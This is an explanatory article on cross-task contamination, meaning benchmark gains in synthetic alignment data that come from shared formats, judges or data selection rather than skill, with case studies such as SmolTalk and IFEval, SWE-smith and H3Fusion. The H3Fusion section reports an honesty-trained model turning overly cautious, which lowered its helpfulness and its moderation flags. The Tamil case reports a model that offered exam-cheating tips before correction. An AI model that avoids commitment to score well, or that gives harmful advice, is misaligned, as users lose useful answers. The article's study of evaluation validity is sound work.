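# Cross-Task Contamination in Synthetic Alignment Data and Its Effect on Benchmark Gains

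## What cross-task contamination is

Cross-task contamination occurs when training a language model on data for one task raises its score on a second task's benchmark by more than its skill at the second task improves. The excess comes from features the two tasks share, which can be the layout of the questions, patterns in the answers, or the preferences of the model that grades the responses. The problem arises with synthetic alignment data, which one language model writes or ranks to train another to be helpful, honest or safe, or to follow instructions. Developers often design each dataset to improve a skill that a benchmark measures, then train a single model on all the datasets. The term "cross-task contamination" is not settled, and researchers have studied parts of the problem under several other names.

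### Training data and benchmark scores

A language model fresh from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, tends to continue a question with more questions. Instruction data teaches it to answer. Each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers usually leave the prompt out of the error that training reduces, so the model learns from the responses. Layout tokens, such as a bullet or a closing "The answer is", count toward that error just as content tokens do, so SFT teaches the model a way of answering as well as the answers themselves.

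Preference data adds a comparison: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. One use for it is to train a reward model, which gives each response a number $r$ such that the probability of preferring the chosen response is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses with a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It changes the language model itself, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. Under either method the only signal is which response won. If the winners also tend to be longer or more neatly laid out, the model learns length and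 layout too.

Developers generate this data with a model, called the generator or teacher, mainly because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent. In *Lecture 7*, he says the switch to synthetic data came with GPT-4-class models, because earlier models were too unreliable. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, synthetic data has largely replaced human-written instruction data, but frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

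Two of Lambert's rules of thumb explain why contamination is a natural by-product of creating synthetic alignment data. First, synthetic preference data has much less noise but much more bias than human preference data, and a consistent bias is easy for a model to learn. Second, the best prompts for instruction tuning resemble the tasks of interest. When a benchmark is used to represent the task, following this advice means writing data that looks like the benchmark.

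A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and treating its score as a measure of skill requires two inferences. The first is from these items to new items of the same kind. The second is from that kind of item to the skill in whatever form a user may need it. Reiter (2024), in *data contamination worries*, describes how the first inference can fail. Old summarisation tests use news articles that are now in the training data, so a model could get a perfect score by memorising them, and that score would not measure its ability to summarise new articles. Failures of the second inference are harder to notice. For example, a model can do well on four-option questions about medicine but worse on the same medicine in open conversation.

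### Four routes from a test into training

Suppose a benchmark of everyday arithmetic includes a question about how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. The options are (A) 2 h 25 min, (B) 2 h 35 min, (C) 2 h 45 min and (D) 3 h 35 min. A program marks each response by looking for a letter at the end.

An exact duplicate is a training item that contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. For the train question, this would be the same question, perhaps with the options on separate lines.

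A semantic duplicate of a test item is worded differently but has the same core, so a model that learns to solve the duplicate can also solve the test item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call training on such duplicates "soft contamination" in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They give a real example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. One test item is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training corpus contained a differently written function that does the same job.

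A model can practice a test's task format without seeing any test items. Suppose a developer generates four-option questions about the history of Portugal, none involving clock times, and every response ends with "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter. The student, the model trained on the generator's output, still learns to put a letter where the marking program looks for it, and perhaps also to rule out implausible options. Lambert reproduces a prompt that requires the exact words "Therefore, the answer is". Tülu 3, an openly documented training project, used it to test models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge in many subjects.

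Shared judge preferences can affect scores when no program can mark the response and a language model judges it instead. Suppose a model generates the responses for a travel-planning dataset, always with a one-line summary, a bulleted list and a friendly offer of more help. A benchmark of medical explanations then uses the same model as its judge. A student model trained on the travel dataset explains asthma in the same format, and the judge, which prefers that format, gives it a higher mark than the medical content deserves.

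Only some of these routes lead from one task's dataset to another task's benchmark. Duplicates mainly affect the benchmark they duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the gains from semantic duplicates mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, although the related benchmarks available to them were imperfect controls. Duplicates turn up in a dataset for some other task only by accident. For example, Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team found prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. This is ordinary contamination in an unexpected place, and deleting the items removes it.

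Format practice and judge preferences transfer easily between tasks because neither depends on the subject. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned older models on the training sets of multiple-choice benchmarks other than MMLU, and the models' MMLU scores rose. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a student model inherits style, format and wording from the model that generated its training data, and how a judge related to that generator favours these features regardless of the response's quality. The judge may be the generator itself, its ancestor or descendant, or another model in the same family.

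The benchmark can also influence training without leaving a trace in the text of the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated use of the same evaluator as a separate mechanism, alongside near-duplicates and related samples on both sides of the split. A developer who tries twenty data mixtures and keeps the one with the best score has fitted the mixture to the benchmark, even if every training item is new. Such selection can favour any of the four routes, so it has more to do with how a dataset is built than with what it contains.

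### Contamination and useful transfer

Learning one skill often improves another, and developers want this kind of transfer. But a model can also gain on another task's benchmark by learning a quirk that the training data shares with the test, and the same dataset can easily produce both kinds of gain. Suppose training on synthetic contract summaries raises a model's score on a multiple-choice test about contracts. If the model has become better at finding the relevant clause, the gain will remain when the questions are open-ended and when someone else grades the answers. But if one generator wrote both the dataset and the test, and it tends to make the correct statement the longest, the model may have learned to pick the longest option. That gain will disappear once the options are equally long.

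The word "contamination" is debatable here. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leak that provides a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. The definition excludes "prior task understanding", an ability to do the task that comes from other sources, so it also excludes most format practice. The habit of choosing the longest option is harder to classify, because it points to correct labels even though no test item has leaked.

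A stronger objection is that format practice removes an error instead of adding one, because a model that knows a fact but cannot express it as a lettered choice scores too low. There is good evidence of this gap. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked a language model's ability to handle facts in several question formats during pretraining. Sentence completion emerged after 70,000 training steps, multiple-choice answering after 99,000, and verification only in the third stage of pretraining. How much the model seemed to know would therefore have depended on the format of the test.

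The objection is right about a single model considered alone, but not about comparisons, which are what people mostly use benchmark scores for. If one model has practised the format and another has not, the difference between their scores is not a difference in skill. The same problem arises when comparing one model before and after training on a new dataset, which is the comparison behind any claim that the dataset improved reasoning or honesty. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training with knowledge of the test task as malpractice, but they show that it confounds comparisons between models. "Contamination" in the cross-task sense likewise describes the score and does not imply that anyone cheated.

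### What a gain consists of

It helps to write the reported gain on a benchmark as a sum:

$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = \Delta_{\text{skill}} + \Delta_{\text{format and pattern}} + \Delta_{\text{item}}.$$

Item leakage, $\Delta_{\text{item}}$, is the part of the benchmark gain that would disappear if fresh items of the same kind replaced the test items. The format and pattern gain is the part that would then disappear if the layout, the regularities in the answers and the judge also changed. On benchmarks with a model as judge, it includes the higher scores the judge gives to an inherited style. The skill gain is what remains. Cross-task contamination is part of the format and pattern gain, and useful transfer is part of the skill gain.

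In an invented example, a new dataset raises a score from 52 to 64. The gain is 8 points on fresh questions in the same format and 3 points on fresh questions that call for a free answer. Item leakage then accounts for 4 of the 12 points, format and patterns for 5, and skill for 3. The original two scores can't separate these three parts, because they would be the same if all 12 points came from skill or from memorised answers.

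An experiment by Palavalli and colleagues shows the ambiguity. They continued pretraining one copy of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on the test examples of a summarisation dataset, and another copy on an equal number of other examples from the same dataset. They then fine-tuned both copies on the dataset's training examples. The two mostly scored about the same, so a reader could not have told from the final scores which one had seen the test. This result may not hold for current models, since larger models show stronger contamination effects, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025).

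Searching the training data for test items addresses only $\Delta_{\text{item}}$, one of the three terms. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares each of its 1,535 training tasks for computer agents with 3,251 evaluation instances, because reuse or close paraphrase would make it hard to tell a capability gain from memorisation. The comparison includes benchmarks far from terminal work, such as school mathematics and airline customer service, which is sensible when data may cross tasks. Even if such a search finds no overlap, it doesn't show how the gain is split between skill and format.

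The sum simplifies in two ways. First, the parts interact. Lambert notes that changing the prompt format can take a model from 60% to near zero, and at that point no gain in skill will show up in the score. Second, the format term can be negative. NuminaMath and MetaMath, two popular open sets of mathematics problems, mark the final answer differently, one with a box command and the other after the words "The answer is:". According to Lambert, training on both can give worse results than training on one. The score can therefore stay flat even when skill improves, and a developer who watches only the total may throw away good data.

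### How the terms developed

In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) first defined contamination very broadly, as any breach in the strict control of datasets that an experiment requires. They then distinguished exposure to a dataset's annotation guidelines, its raw text and its labels. They also warned early on that contamination can spread through synthetic data when a model is distilled from a closed teacher that is itself contaminated.

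The term closest to cross-task contamination is "task contamination", from Li and Flanigan's *Task Contamination* (2023). It means that pretraining data contains training examples of the tested task, so an evaluation described as zero-shot or few-shot is not really so. Li and Flanigan tested 12 models and found that they beat a trivial baseline (always guessing the most common label) more often on datasets older than their training data than on newer ones. They also searched the instruction data of two models trained on the output of OpenAI models. Vicuna's data held 33 examples of a textual inference task called RTE, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher on that task than LLaMA, its base model. But Alpaca, the other model, gained 24.2% on a task with no examples in its data, so the link between contamination found in the data and higher scores is loose. Task contamination differs from cross-task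 contamination in that the examples belong to the task being tested.

Later authors use different terms. Cheng and colleagues start from simple overlap, where at least one item appears in both the training set and the test set. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, avoid the loaded word "contamination" and use "train-test overlap" instead. Neither usage covers format practice or a shared judge. Other terms are "training on the test task" for the use of task knowledge, "preference leakage" for a shared judge, and "soft contamination" for reworded items. Even for ordinary contamination, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) says it is "surprisingly difficult" to define precisely which examples count. The contamination rates that two studies report for the same model may therefore measure different things.

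## How a benchmark enters the synthetic data built for it

A developer who builds synthetic data for a skill usually collects seed prompts, lists the constraints or sub-skills to cover, prompts the generator with a few examples, filters the output, and decides how much of it to mix with other data. A benchmark can influence each of these steps, and it can influence most of them even if the developer uses no test items.

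### What each step can take from a benchmark

A benchmark enters synthetic data most directly through seed prompts. Many benchmarks come with a training set as well as a test set, and a generator can turn a few thousand training questions into many more. AugGSM8K expands the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, in this way. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe training a small open model at Hugging Face, with AugGSM8K making up 0.02% of the last trillion tokens of pretraining, or about 200 million. This breaks no rule, since the training set exists for training. But rewritten questions tend to keep the length, vocabulary and number of steps of the originals, which the test questions share.

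A list of constraints contains no questions, so it is harder to recognise as benchmark material. IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, combines ordinary requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. If a developer gives the generator IFEval's list of constraint types, the generator can write entirely new requests that still use the same types of constraint.

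Example items pass finer detail into the synthetic data. Suppose a developer shows the generator the train question from the previous section and asks for more in that style. The generator writes about ferries and buses, but it may keep the pattern of wrong options, with one ten minutes too short, one ten minutes too long and one an hour too long. A student trained on these questions can learn to choose the option that is ten minutes longer than one option and ten minutes shorter than another, without reading the timetable.

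The generator's own training data may also have included the benchmark, which can then enter the synthetic data even if the developer never puts it in a prompt. Magpie, a popular generation method, gives the generator only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the generator writes the user's prompt. The output therefore depends almost entirely on what the generator has already learned, so the warning from Sainz and colleagues about contaminated teachers applies here.

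Filtering normally removes benchmark material, but it can also add some if the developer uses the benchmark's own scoring program to decide which examples to keep. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026) ran a short pilot that trained their Tamil-English model on 2,962 constraint-following examples checked with the official scoring program of IndicIFEval, a version of IFEval for Indian languages. The model gained 7 points on constraint prompts generated for the pilot, but it did not reach the 2-point gain on IndicIFEval that they had set as the threshold. It also began to copy template text into unrelated answers.

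### IFEval's wording in SmolTalk

SmolTalk, the instruction dataset that Ben Allal and colleagues built for SmolLM2, shows several of these steps in one pipeline. They describe the constraints in one subset, Smol-Constraint, as "similar to the ones found in IFEval". To build this subset, they used the Magpie method to have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model than SmolLM2, write 550,000 instructions and responses under a system prompt aimed at such constraints. Removing conflicting constraints and incorrect responses left 56,300 pairs. They then deleted every pair that shared a run of ten words with IFEval, which left about 36,000.

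That last step removed 36% of the pairs that had passed the quality filter, which is a lot of shared wording for text that was supposed to be new. The overlap could have come from the system prompt or from the generator's memory of IFEval, and the count doesn't show which.

An IFEval prompt consists of a request, which is specific to the item, and one or more constraints written from reusable templates. Kumaresan and colleagues point out that the ten-word filter removes the prompts but keeps the templates. One of their examples, "at least 3 placeholders represented by square brackets", is eight words long, so a ten-word match catches it only if the neighbouring words match too. Once the generator puts the phrase into a new request, it can pass the filter.

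Ben Allal and colleagues fine-tuned the SmolLM2 base model on a general conversation dataset, then on the same dataset plus three specialised sets: Smol-Constraint, a summarisation set and a rewriting set. With these sets added, the IFEval score rose from 35.5 to 48.2. No other benchmark score in the comparison rose by more than 1.2 points, and GSM8K fell by 4.4.

We'd expect a gain this concentrated if the model had learned to follow constraints in general, but also if it had learned IFEval's particular constraints. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, nor does it separate the effect of Smol-Constraint from that of the other two sets. Testing between the two explanations requires constraints that the data didn't imitate, which the later benchmark IFBench was meant to provide.

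### How the signal reaches other datasets

A benchmark can also affect data built for other tasks, because developers reuse parts of a pipeline. The same Qwen model wrote all three specialised sets in SmolTalk. For the summarisation and rewriting sets, Ben Allal and colleagues also generated one collection of emails, tweets, LinkedIn posts and notes, then had the model produce about a million summaries and 600,000 rewrites from it. Any pattern in the model's writing or in those source texts can therefore appear in the data for both tasks. If a rewriting test used similar emails, the summarisation data would give some practice for it.

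Benchmark wording can also spread when whole datasets are reused. When Kumaresan and colleagues pretrained their Tamil model, they added instruction data in the final stage, during which the learning rate falls. One source contained Tamil translations of constraint conversations from SmolTalk, a synthetic English dataset. IFEval's wording had thus passed from the English benchmark into SmolTalk, then into a Tamil translation, and then into a different team's pretraining data, so a search of that team's fine-tuning data would not find it.

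The Tamil portion of IndicIFEval allows a comparison because it has one subset translated from IFEval and another built on native Tamil text. The pretraining corpus contains no IndicIFEval prompts, but it does contain the instruction wording of the translated subset. After the final pretraining stage, and before any fine-tuning, the model scored 19.6% on the translated subset and 10.0% on the native one. An earlier checkpoint, which the team had fine-tuned before the final stage, scored 13.9% on the translated subset.

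Kumaresan and colleagues say that these scores are consistent with the exposure but don't isolate its effect. The final stage also changed the rest of the data, the learning rate and the context length, and the translated subset could simply be easier. Later scores count somewhat against that last explanation. After fine-tuning, the public preview version scored 15.3% on the translated subset and 19.3% on the native one. If the translated subset were easier for every model, its score should have stayed higher, but this is weak evidence because fine-tuning changes many things at once. The team reports the native subset as its measure of instruction following and warns that the translated score may be too high.

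Few teams could trace a phrase this far, because few keep an inventory of every pretraining document. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 29 practitioners and responsible-AI experts at 14 organisations in the United States in 2024. Practitioners used generative models to write both training and evaluation data, and most validated the results by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". Reading a sample can reveal a wrong answer, but it is unlikely to reveal that a well-formed instruction uses the same template as a test in another dataset.

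### Choosing data by its score

The last step in the pipeline is choosing the data mixture. While pretraining SmolLM2, Ben Allal and colleagues watched benchmark scores and changed the mixture whenever they saw a weakness. They once looked for a web-text ratio that would improve MMLU scores in the lettered format, and found that more of one source helped slightly. For fine-tuning, they compared mathematics datasets by score. NuminaMath did best on the MATH benchmark and MetaMathQA did best on GSM8K, so they included both. Lambert warns about the conflicting answer markers in these two datasets.

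The developers held out three benchmarks during pretraining, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The base model scored 19.4 on it, against 13.7 for the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is better evidence than a lead on a benchmark they had monitored. But they later added 100,000 examples from the OpenHermes dataset because training on it gave good MMLU-Pro results, and they chose UltraFeedback as preference data partly because it raised the MMLU-Pro score. The finished model scored 19.3, so selecting by MMLU-Pro doesn't seem to have inflated the score much, but the benchmark was no longer an independent test of that model.

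Selection matters more when the candidates differ in how closely they resemble the test. SWE-bench asks a coding agent to fix real reported problems in 12 Python repositories and runs unit tests on the result. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked subset of 500 tasks. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) produces training data for the same skill by putting bugs into working code. It excludes all 12 SWE-bench repositories and generates about 50,000 tasks from 128 others. For each task, a language model was given the change that caused the bug, a test that now failed and the output of the test run, and wrote a problem report in the style of a GitHub issue. The tasks therefore follow the layout of SWE-bench, even though they come from different repositories.

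Yang and colleagues compared four ways of making bugs by training a small model on each kind and testing it on SWE-bench Verified:

| How the bug arises | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A model undoes an old pull request (a proposed code change) | 9.2% ± 1.7 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 8.8% ± 1.7 |
| A program alters the code mechanically | 8.6% ± 1.8 |
| A model inserts a bug on request | 5.7% ± 1.5 |

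They expected the undone pull requests to rank first, because these most resemble SWE-bench. They then collected more data of the top two kinds and trained a larger model, which solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 33.4 points more than its starting model.

The headline result therefore comes from the same benchmark used to choose the data. The top three methods score within the noise of each other. If all four methods were equally good and the ± figures were standard errors, the best would beat the average by about one standard error through luck, or less than 2 points, which can't explain a gain of 33. Any gain from choosing data that resembles the benchmark, however, would persist if the experiment were repeated. A comparison on SWE-bench Verified alone can't show whether the chosen data teaches bug fixing better or only resembles the benchmark more closely, though real bugs from real pull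 requests may well be the best training for fixing real bugs.

A later result has the same problem. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a coding agent that reached 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so the 40.2% was soon surpassed. It also compares SWE-smith with a smaller dataset, SWE-Gym, and finds that SWE-smith gives slightly worse results despite its size. The paper explains this by arguing that real data beats synthetic data. However, SWE-Gym applies SWE-bench's own collection method to other repositories, so it is both more real and more like the test. SWE-smith is still in use. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on it and evaluates them on SWE-bench Verified.

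### Training on what the model got wrong

Another way to choose data is to find the test items the model fails and write training examples for them. Kumaresan and colleagues did this openly and reported which scores got worse.

After the first fine-tuning, the team's model got its own name wrong, offered tips for cheating in an exam and failed to give a helpline number to a user who described thoughts of self-harm. The team wrote scenarios for each failure, and a teacher model turned these into conversations. Scripts rejected conversations that broke rules, such as the requirement that a crisis reply include the helpline number in its opening sentences. The team then trained the model on the accepted conversations in three short rounds, mixing in earlier data so that the model would keep its other abilities.

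Replies to the probes improved. The model gave the helpline number in 7 of 10 crisis replies by the end, up from none after the first of the three rounds, and fully correct answers about its identity rose from 6 to 8 of 15. There was no detectable change on a separate set of 50 everyday prompts, which had influenced neither the data nor the choice of model. The model from before the three rounds, the model after them and a control trained only on the earlier data averaged between 21.0 and 22.3 usable replies. A modest improvement could easily go undetected with only 50 prompts, but the contrast with the crisis probe is large.

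A scan for shared runs of five characters found no copied evaluation prompts in the new data. Even so, some training scenarios match all five safety items in the team's first set of open conversation prompts, two items in the crisis probe and three in the identity probe. Those scenarios stayed in the released model's data, so Kumaresan and colleagues say its scores on the matching items, on the safety category of that first set and on both probes are not independent tests. The same applies to the preview model.

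They also distinguish two kinds of exposure. An evaluation set has "data-design exposure" if failures on it shaped the training examples. It has "selection exposure" if developers relied on its scores when deciding between checkpoints, learning rates or data mixes. Their tool-calling result has selection exposure. The released model chose the right tool for all 25 prompts, but they had used those prompts to choose checkpoints, and the training data contains the descriptions of the tools.

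Developers are right to fix a bad crisis reply found in testing, but the same test can then no longer measure whether the model handles crises in general, so they have to write new prompts to find out.

### One dataset for each alignment goal

Some alignment research builds this closeness into the design by training on one part of a benchmark and testing on the rest. In *H3Fusion*, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024) wanted to combine three versions of LLaMA-2 7B, each fine-tuned for one goal. They used these sources:

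| Goal | Training data | Test data | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 20,000 Alpaca instructions with responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 805 AlpacaEval instructions | GPT-4o, comparing each response with one from text-davinci-003 |
| Harmlessness | The safe examples among 27,186 BeaverTails question-answer pairs | Questions from 3,021 other BeaverTails pairs | A moderation model from the BeaverTails project |
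| Honesty | 1,425 question-answer pairs from half of TruthfulQA | 409 questions from the other half | GPT-Judge, a pair of fine-tuned GPT-3 models proposed with TruthfulQA |

For harmlessness and honesty, the training data, the test and the grader come from the same project. For helpfulness, the training and test instructions come from different sets, but the test compares the trained model against the same model that wrote its training responses.

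The goals were less separate than the datasets suggest. The moderation model flagged as harmful 42% of the base model's responses to BeaverTails questions, 33% of those from the model trained for harmlessness, and 3.2% of those from the model trained for honesty on TruthfulQA. Tekin and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA-trained model as overly cautious, and its win rate for helpfulness was 6.8%, below the base model's 13.8%. A model that avoids committing itself gives a moderation model little to flag. This comes close to a pure case of cross-task contamination, since much of the improvement seems to reflect how the model answers rather than a better grasp of what is harmful.

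Later papers have repeated the TruthfulQA numbers in a confusing form. The benchmark has 817 questions, each with several correct and incorrect answers. Pairing every question with each of its answers gives up to 5,678 examples, or about seven per question. Tekin and colleagues trained on 408 questions, which gave them 1,425 examples, or about 3.5 per question, and kept the other 409 for testing. The lower ratio would make sense if they used only the correct answers. On this reading, 5,678 is the size of the whole expanded benchmark, not of any training set.

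Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, adopt the same split but write that the samples "are further expanded to 5,678 samples for training". Their *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) repeats the figure for a newer system. Taken literally, the figure is hard to reconcile with a clean split, because getting 5,678 examples from 408 questions would take about 14 answers per question, twice the benchmark's average. Either they created extra examples in some other way, or the training data included the test questions, or the number is a mistake carried over from the description of the full benchmark. A mistake seems most likely to me, since they say they follow the earlier split, but the wording alone doesn't confirm it. If the training sets did differ, the method may not explain why the 2025 paper reports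 an honesty score of 63.0 for its honesty-trained LLaMA-2 7B, against 41.1 for the earlier one.

If the split is clean, a higher score on the 409 test questions shows that the model did more than memorise 408 sets of answers, but not that it has become more honest. TruthfulQA collects questions that invite a popular misconception, so a model can gain by learning that the obvious answer to this sort of question is usually wrong. That lesson also works on the test half. It would lead to wrong answers on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, so a test that mixed the two kinds would expose it. A random split can also put two questions about the same myth in different halves, and then learning one helps with the other.

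The scoring is a smaller problem, because all three papers multiply the share of truthful responses by the share of informative ones. Tekin and colleagues describe the product as the percentage of responses that are both, but that is correct only if the two properties are independent. If 60% of responses are truthful and 60% are informative, the product is 36%, but the actual share that are both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Caution makes a response more likely to be truthful and less likely to be informative, so the product can overstate how often an overly cautious model gives responses that are both.

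A train-test split is even less informative when the same model generated both sides. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) taught a model the values in a company's conduct guidelines. They cut the document into 78 passages, used a teacher model to generate 123,000 instruction examples and 164,000 preference examples from them, and divided the samples into training, validation and test sets. That is over 1,500 instruction examples per passage, so if they divided the samples at random, practically every test question shared its passage, prompt template and teacher with examples in the training set. Several of their metrics counted words shared with reference answers. On one of these, BLEU, their best model scored 38.5, against 26.1 for a model trained on the raw document and given a relevant passage with each question. Some of that gap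 may come from a better grasp of the guidelines, but a model that had only learned the teacher's phrasing would also score higher.

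## How practice in one task's format raises scores on another

To measure how much practice with a test's format raises scores, researchers need training data that shares the format but none of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had such data for MMLU, and their experiments are the most direct evidence that training on one task affects scores on another task's benchmark. What they call "training on the test task" takes several forms. The developers of Qwen and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining. The makers of StableLM 2 reformatted some of their pretraining text to resemble question answering, and the teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures through extensive benchmark trials.

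### Newer and older models at equal compute

Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided 56 base models, which have had only pretraining, into those from before and after November 2023. The models range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Since bigger models with more training text score higher anyway, they estimated each model's pretraining compute (six operations per parameter per training token) and fitted this equation to the scores:

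$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy on the benchmark and $C$ is its pretraining compute. Random guessing gives accuracy $r$, which is 0.25 on MMLU, where each question has four options, and about zero on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number. The threshold $c_e$ is the level of log compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and $\alpha$ is the accuracy they gain per unit of log compute above it. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same compute. $\epsilon$ is random noise.

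The estimate of $\theta$ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, so newer models led by about 7 and 19 points. Better training text, better architectures or practice might explain these leads. To test whether practice did, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data and fitted the equation again. Both gaps shrank to about 0.005, or half a point, and neither differed significantly from zero. Many older models that had scored no better than guessing gained 10 points or more, while the newer ones improved little.

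The practice data for MMLU consisted of about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that most of these questions test reading comprehension, whereas MMLU tests general knowledge. Questions about a passage are unlikely to have taught the older models enough law and chemistry to close a 7-point gap, so most of the improvement must come from greater skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

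The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the older models may have caught up partly by learning mathematics. The practice data combined about 600,000 problems from two synthetic collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. MetaMathQA includes rewritten questions from GSM8K's own training set, and that many worked solutions can teach a model to reason about quantities as well as to lay out an answer.

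Practice also lowered the amount of training compute at which models start to beat guessing on MMLU. Without practice, the older models reached that point at around $10^{22}$ operations, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice examples, they reached it at about $6 \times 10^{20}$, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The smaller models evidently already contained some of the answers but couldn't give them as letters without practice.

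Several checks support the main result. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference. When the models were divided by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English, and practice removed these gaps too. The fine-tuning settings might have favoured the older models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also gave each newer model the best of five learning rates, but the MMLU gap changed only from −0.005 to 0.005.

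They then tried to recreate the gap between newer and older models artificially. They fine-tuned copies of the larger older models on the practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both groups received further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points. Practice can therefore produce a gap similar in size to the one between newer and older models, but this doesn't prove that it caused that gap.

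Outsiders can't see how much practice a model has already had, so that last step relies on two assumptions. The first is that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining. The second is that practice saturates, so a model that has had enough gains nothing from more, and giving every model the same extra amount brings them all to the same level. The way the gaps closed on MMLU and GSM8K suggests that the second assumption roughly holds for those benchmarks.

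The finding also applies to models with alignment training. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K before practice, and by 0.1 and 2.7 points after it. Instruction data often includes some benchmark material, so it is unsurprising that the gaps before practice were smaller than among base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that these gaps were still large because the developers of early chat models, such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, prioritized human preference over benchmarks. Later developers explicitly aimed their post-training at benchmark scores.

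### The reformulation test

Another experiment used the same models but changed how the questions were presented. ARC Challenge contains school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Both benchmarks have four possible answers per item, but in their usual "cloze" form the prompt doesn't list them. Instead, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. For the train journey in the first section, it would compare the probabilities of "2 h 25 min", "2 h 35 min" and so on. In MMLU's form, the model reads all four options and chooses a letter.

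Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer and older models with equal compute scored about the same on items in cloze form, with gaps of 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When they rewrote the same items as lettered multiple-choice questions, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice set reduced the gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points. When they converted MMLU's multiple-choice questions to cloze form, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1.

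Memorised items would give a different pattern. If the newer models had seen ARC's answers during training, they should have given the correct answers a higher probability and led in cloze form as well. The same applies to semantic duplicates, the reworded items that Spiesberger and colleagues study. A model could in principle have memorised only the answer letters, but this would explain the results only if many models had done so on three benchmarks and practice on other questions cancelled the advantage.

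So the newer models' lead lies in answering multiple-choice questions. Part of the reason is that small models without practice often have a strong bias towards answering "A". But seeing four options also lets a model compare them and rule some out, which it can't do under cloze scoring. If newer models are better at weighing alternatives, which is a real though narrow ability, the gap would also disappear in cloze form. The test therefore rules out memorised answers as the main explanation more convincingly than it separates familiarity with the format from reasoning about the options.

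### Correcting for unequal practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose to correct for practice by giving every model more of it. Later papers call this method "train-before-test", and it has four steps:

1. Choose training data for the same kind of task as the test, without the test items.
2. Fine-tune every model in the comparison on that data, using enough of it for the benefit to level off.
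3. Run the benchmark on the fine-tuned models.
4. Compare these scores instead of the original ones.

Suppose one developer mixed quiz questions into pretraining and another did not, and their models score 62 and 50. After both models get the same practice with quiz questions, they score 64 and 63. If the practice taught only the format, 11 of the original 12 points between them came from the first model's earlier exposure to quiz questions.

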